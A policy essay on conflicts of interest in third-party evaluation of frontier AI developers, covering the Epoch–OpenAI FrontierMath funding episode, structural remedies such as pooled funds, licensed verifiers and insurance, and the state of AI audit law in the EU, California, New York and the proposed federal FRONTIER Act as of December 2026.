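
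On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in an updated version of its paper around the same time. It later said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until about the time of the o3 launch.

Epoch had not told the public, or many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems, that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see a large share of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on them, and that Epoch was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI for independent checks. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors sooner.

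No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. But people reading about the 25% score needed to know that OpenAI could see many of the answers, and at first they didn't. The hidden access seems more serious than the hidden funding, because a company that has the answers could use them to raise its score, even by accident, while money can't easily change whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right.

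Some of the mathematicians might also have refused to take part if they had known. They had reason to think the test was independent, and OpenAI was one of the companies most likely to benefit from it.

Epoch now publishes much more about its ties to AI companies. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists OpenAI's support for developing FrontierMath and two more FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026, one of them a data audit. It also lists work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch promises to disclose any industry research sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to data, which covers both facts it once withheld. It says it cares about full editorial independence when choosing partners.

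The same page shows that a nonprofit can depend heavily on a single donor. Epoch lists about $47.8 million in grants since June 2022 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. These grants make up more than 95% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount, though Epoch leaves out gifts below $70,000. Epoch also discloses that it invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks, so it gains when those companies do well.

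Epoch discloses the client, year and project for its work with companies, but not the fee, and it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. Readers can now see that OpenAI has been a client several times, but they can't work out how much of Epoch's income comes from OpenAI or from developers as a whole.

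## Ways to separate the evaluator from the firm

Epoch now tells readers which AI companies pay it, but those companies still decide whether to hire it again. Disclosure alone leaves the developer with all four of its powers over the evaluator: choosing it, paying it, granting it access and influencing what it publishes. Other arrangements would remove some of these powers. The table shows a typical version of each arrangement.

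| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who publishes | What it eases | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and limits on income from one client | Developer | Developer | Developer | Evaluator, under its contract | Fear of losing one large client | The developer's choice of evaluator and control of access |
| Rotation and cooling-off periods | Developer | Developer | Developer | Evaluator, under its contract | Hope of repeat work or a job | The developer's choice of successor |
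| Pooled fund | Fund | Developers jointly | Developer | Evaluator, under the fund's terms | Shopping for a lenient evaluator; fear of losing fees | Dependence on the developer for access |
| Government evaluator | Government | Taxpayers or a levy | Developer, under a legal duty if there is one | Government | Shopping and fees; also access, if there is a legal duty | Political pressure, secrecy and a shortage of staff |
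| Licensed private verifier | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Developer, under a legal duty | Developer, with redactions | Refusals of access; unqualified evaluators | Shopping and fear of losing fees |
| Liability insurance | Insurer, which the developer chooses | Developer, through premiums | Developer, as a condition of cover | Possibly nobody | Leniency that costs the inspector nothing | Harm above the policy limit |
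| Re-inspection of evaluators' work | Oversight body | Government or a levy | Developer and first evaluator | Oversight body | The low chance that anyone exposes a soft report | The developer's choice of the first evaluator |

### Disclosure and limits on income

Brundage and colleagues would require evaluators to disclose their financial ties, ideally in a public register, and would standardise the contracts they sign with developers. Disclosure mainly helps readers, who can be more sceptical of an evaluator with a large contract at stake. Standard contracts may do more to change what evaluators write. If all evaluators insist on the same minimum access and right to publish, a developer can't look for one that accepts weaker terms, though it can still look for the most lenient one.

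They also want to limit how much an evaluator earns from any one client, but they think the limit for AI may have to be higher than the 10% or 15% of annual fees that other fields often use. A 10% limit requires at least ten clients and a 15% limit at least seven, and there are barely that many leading AI developers. An evaluator could also find clients outside frontier AI.

A strict limit on the share of an evaluator's fees that can come from one client would favour large evaluators. An audit at AAL-2, the second of the paper's assurance levels, costs $1 million or more, so under a 10% limit the evaluator would need at least $10 million a year in fees. Accenture would pass easily even if its Faculty team worked mostly for Anthropic. Applying the limit to the team instead of the whole company would fix this, but few specialist teams could meet it.

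The proposed rule on share ownership is also a compromise. Lead auditors could not hold a direct stake in the company they audit, but other team members could hold one if they disclosed it. A complete ban could leave too few people to do the work, because many experts own shares in AI companies.

None of this reduces access dependence, which affects even an evaluator that charges no fees.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't make auditors depend directly on the company they audit. With that deadline close, Anthropic still pays Faculty directly.

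### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Koivula and Tlaie propose that evaluators who work with a single AI company rotate after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in the UK already must. An evaluator in its last year has less repeat business to protect. It also knows that a successor will soon examine the same systems and may ask why nobody mentioned a problem. Rotation could therefore interrupt the gradual escalation that Moore and colleagues described at Enron.

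The developer would still choose the successor. If only three evaluators are qualified, each can expect to return after the other two have had a turn, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, and false reports were still common.

Rotation also wastes knowledge, because a new team would have to learn much of what its predecessor already knew about the company's systems and data. One compromise is to keep the evaluator but replace the people who lead its work, though the rest of its staff would still want to keep the company as a client.

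Cooling-off periods apply to individuals. Brundage and colleagues want them for moves between developer and evaluator in both directions, but accept that long waits could exclude too many of the few available experts. As an alternative, they suggest letting a recent employee work on an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor without such ties.

The lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. The paper doesn't treat this as a decisive objection, because it could happen under any conflict rule. It suggests making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

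### A fund that chooses the evaluator

Developers could pay into a pooled fund that someone else uses to hire the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote in July 2025, top companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million.

Even the smallest of these contributions should cover one company's evaluation at the higher assurance levels. The shortage of qualified people would probably be a bigger constraint than money.

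The fund would select and pay the evaluators, so a developer couldn't shop for a lenient one or threaten to withhold payment. Evaluators would still want repeat work, but it would come from the fund, so this helps only if the fund rewards accuracy. The researchers in Gujarat could reward accuracy because they had independent readings for comparison.

Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. They would ask the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. Companies would also have a say in who qualifies as an evaluator. They have relevant knowledge but could use that influence to exclude their harshest critics.

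A voluntary fund could also come to depend on the companies being evaluated, as an evaluator they pay directly does. If five companies each supply a fifth of the fund's money, one that dislikes its latest evaluation can threaten to withdraw its share. A compulsory levy would remove that threat.

The developer would still control access. Koivula and Tlaie propose giving evaluators a protected way to report interference and penalising companies that retaliate, but a voluntary body can't do much to punish a company that is free to leave. A fund could at least require its members to accept whichever evaluator it sends and to give that evaluator a fixed minimum of access. A member that refused would then be breaking a commitment it made before anyone knew what the evaluator might find.

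### Government evaluators

A government can choose its own evaluators, pay them from taxes and, if the law allows, compel a developer to let them in. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. They think private firms under public oversight may be more efficient at black-box tests and at audits of governance and security. Private evaluators would therefore still do much of the examination of a company's safety practices, and the question of who picks and pays them would remain.

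One rough first estimate is that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff for AI auditing, comparable to staffing in nuclear safety and the life sciences. Hiring that many people would be hard because developers want the same experts.

Governments could also appoint private auditors. In the paper's idealised comparison, these auditors have a reason to do good work because they want the government to choose them again. However, public tendering is slower, and the paper notes that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest in practice, for instance because they also do consulting.

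Government evaluators face other pressures. A government that wants its own companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals may not welcome a finding that would delay a release, and one that buys AI for its armed forces is also the developers' customer. A government may also classify the results, so an agency with full access might publish nothing, whereas METR has published reports on Anthropic, though they have gaps.

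US Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone aren't enough, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The same commentary warns of a bottleneck if, say, only three firms qualify as inspectors and every appointment takes nine months. Its warning is about private assessors, but an understaffed government agency could cause the same delay.

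### The dispute over licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, developed the idea of regulatory markets. The government sets a required level of safety and licenses private regulators to achieve it. AI developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which the government holds to the standard. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a version called private governance, which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. The licensed bodies are usually called independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

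AI Frontiers' essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises the case for licensed private verifiers. Legislators and agencies understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and fixed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to improve their methods. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, cites the advantage of keeping detailed technical standards out of the law. Fathom (2026) adds that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work "does not hold up in the field".

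The essay objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers. The verifiers would then compete to please developers, who may care about speed, price and a favourable result as well as accuracy. Competition improves a product when the buyer wants a better one, but the public, which most needs an accurate report, isn't the buyer.

Supporters can reply that a licence sets a minimum standard, but the government has to notice when a verifier falls below it, and the case for private verifiers rests on the government's lack of expertise. Judging a verifier may be easier than judging a model, since an agency can compare several verifiers, ask one to repeat another's work and see what goes wrong later. But these checks work much better for common failures than for a catastrophe that may happen only once or never.

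The main federal proposal for licensed verifiers is the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Verifiers would have to show the Commerce Department that they are independent of the AI industry and report their sources of funding. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the catastrophic risk from models it had verified did not stay acceptably low. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer hadn't carried out, which would give verifiers a reason to put their warnings in writing.

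The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct, not just carelessness, by clear and convincing evidence. Some researchers think the threat of lawsuits keeps US financial auditors candid, so the bill would deny AI verifiers one of the stronger incentives that auditors have. Without any protection, perhaps nobody would take the job, since one catastrophe could bankrupt any evaluator. A limit on damages would have dealt with that problem and kept some of the deterrent.

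The bill's standard also leaves a lot of room for judgement. A model's catastrophic risk is acceptable if its anticipated benefits outweigh that risk, given the likelihood and size of both. A verifier who expects AI to cure several major diseases could accept a risk that a less hopeful one would reject, and a developer could tell from a verifier's past writing which kind it was hiring.

The objection to developers choosing their own verifiers seems right, but it doesn't rule out licensing. A government could license private verifiers and either assign them to developers itself or have a fund do so. This would keep most of the expertise that Hadfield's supporters want. It would also reduce competition for developers' business, which is the part of the system most likely to encourage leniency.

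### Liability insurance

A proposal in AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would lose its own money if it judged the risk too leniently. It could send inspectors, charge careful companies less and refuse to cover a company that didn't give the inspectors enough access.

Koivula and Tlaie think insurers could encourage AI evaluation by cutting premiums for companies that undergo it. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie describe this as the beginning of the first TÜV, part of what is now a worldwide system of safety inspection.

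They also see the main difficulty with insurance, which is that an AI disaster, unlike a car crash, could hit many people around the world at once. Insurers can learn from thousands of car crashes a year and spread the cost among many drivers. Insurers have no similar record of AI catastrophes, and a single one could cost more than they can pay.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a model causes $50 billion of damage, and the developer's policy pays out up to $1 billion. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $10 million. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $250 million of expected damage a year but save the insurer only $5 million. The insurer therefore has no reason to require the safeguard or to offer a discount large enough to cover its cost.

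The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes incidents that cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a $1 billion policy would run out at that threshold. Insurance should work better for smaller, more frequent harms, such as data leaks or faulty code, because insurers would soon notice if they had priced these wrongly.

Insurance also depends on liability law. An insurer pays only for harm its client is legally responsible for, so if victims can't win in court, the insurer has little reason to worry about the risk. Koivula and Tlaie want laws that clearly assign responsibility for harm from advanced AI. A policy that excluded the worst risks would also give the insurer no reason to inspect for them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' pending requests about which AI risks they may exclude, and to require the frontier companies they buy from to carry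 explicit AI cover.

The developer could still shop around for an insurer that asks few questions, but an insurer that misjudged the risk would have to pay the resulting claims, up to the limit of the policy. The public might learn very little, however. An insurer has no obvious reason to publish its inspectors' findings, and it has a reason not to, since people suing the developer could use a damaging report against both companies.

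### Checking the evaluators' work

A separate body can check an evaluator's work, regardless of who chooses and pays the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB, which Congress created after the Enron scandal. It would be a nonprofit whose standards need government approval, and it could hold evaluators to account, for example by revoking their accreditation. It could also maintain a public tracker of each company's safety policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions.

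Re-inspection mainly raises the chance that someone exposes an overly lenient report. In the earlier example, an honest report costs the evaluator $2 million. Raising the chance of exposure from 5% to 20% cuts the loss from exposure needed to make honesty financially worthwhile from $40 million to $10 million.

AI evaluations are harder to repeat than the pollution readings in Gujarat. By the time a second team arrives, the developer may have replaced the model, changed its monitoring or shut the system down, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face incident. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to record their procedures, evidence and reasoning in enough detail for another auditor to reproduce their approach. They also suggest setting the questions and success criteria before anyone sees the results, which would make it harder to soften the criteria afterwards.

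The checkers would need to see the same confidential material as the first evaluator. Without a legal right to it, they too would depend on the developer for access. Re-inspection is best at catching skipped tests, misreported numbers and omitted evidence, and is less useful against lenient judgements.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The White House accord isn't enforceable, so any legal duty to bring in outside evaluators must come from elsewhere. The table lists the main rules, and a dash means there is no detail.

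| Rule | Status | Is outside evaluation mandatory? | Who selects and pays? | What must be published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use; companies choose whether to sign | For signatories, in some circumstances | Developer selects; payment – | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | – | Safety framework and a report on each new frontier model |
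| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | No | – | Information about registered auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted and since amended | No section specifically on audits | – | Developers' disclosures |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes, if enacted | Developer selects and pays | A summary and a redacted report |

Companies can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Koivula and Tlaie note that the code requires independent assessments in certain situations. Exceptions include cases where a model is similarly safe to one the company has already assessed, or where the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Because the company conducts the search, it also chooses the evaluator.

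Signatories have to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the Code doesn't specify what this means in practice. Access may count as appropriate if it follows best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative process. They suggest matching these to three levels:

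- Black-box access and minimal information would count as best practice, and might be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.
- Grey-box access and substantial information would count as the state of the art, and would suit a model with a significant jump in capability.
- White-box access and comprehensive information would count as more innovative, and would suit a very large jump or a release decision that depends on the results.

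This is the paper's own interpretation, and a developer could argue for a weaker one. The time evaluators get also varies a lot. According to the paper, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, it requires certain developers to publish safety frameworks, report specified critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. Large developers must also disclose how much they used outside evaluators, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

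Two newer California laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they don't require companies to get an audit as a condition of doing business in the state. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only people on the register may conduct a "covered AI audit", which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of state-approved verification organisations.

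Registered auditors may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone to the audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The last rule would stop a developer's former head of monitoring from auditing that monitoring six months after leaving, but it wouldn't stop the developer from offering the auditor a job.

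According to the AI Frontiers essay, SB 813 failed. The version the essay describes would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met a private body's standards. Under the laws as signed, an audit can help reduce a company's liability, according to Mondaq, so some companies may get one voluntarily. Connecticut is trying something similar in a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

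Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the California bills because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the bills. On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order that moved some deadlines up by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies.

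California's SB 1119 requires companies that operate companion chatbots to get independent child-safety audits, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* explains. The state does not yet require outside audits for catastrophic risk.

New York has replaced its original RAISE Act with a new version. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has ten sections, including ones on transparency requirements, reporting, and disclosure by large frontier developers. No section specifically covers outside audits, so the law seems to rely on developers' own disclosures, much like SB 53.

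The FRONTIER Act would go much further. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and would require two kinds of outside review. The first is an annual audit of whether a company has substantially complied with its own safety framework. This audit would apply to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years.

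Under the bill, the developer could choose and pay its auditor, but the payment couldn't depend on the audit's results, and neither company could have a financial interest in the other. For example, if Anthropic still owns shares in Goodfire, it couldn't hire Goodfire as its auditor. It's less clear whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would count as a financial interest. The bill doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client.

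Licensed verifiers would carry out the other review. It would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period, and would cover internal use of their models as well as releases. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework and practices were adequate, so a company couldn't pass by following a weak framework. The process would go like this:

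1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The report must describe any material limits on scope or access.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier in writing how it will fix any problems.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those fixes are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, with a description of the redactions and the reasons for them.

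The government would therefore have the full report before the developer redacted it. A developer could still ask for milder wording in an earlier draft, since the bill requires the verifier to submit only the finished report to the government and the developer at the same time. Federal officials or participating state attorneys general could ask the department to review a redaction they thought went too far. The department could also order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings. A developer that broke the rules on access or publication could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

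These rights are stronger than any METR or Apollo has obtained by agreement, especially on access and redactions. But the bill still lets the developer choose its own verifier. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would have to report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry.

CBS News reported in September that OpenAI supports mandatory third-party audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill that would require them (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Fathom supports the bill and wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

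The bill hasn't become law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September and that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in areas including third-party audits. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version in which more protective state laws would survive, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text wasn't yet available. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
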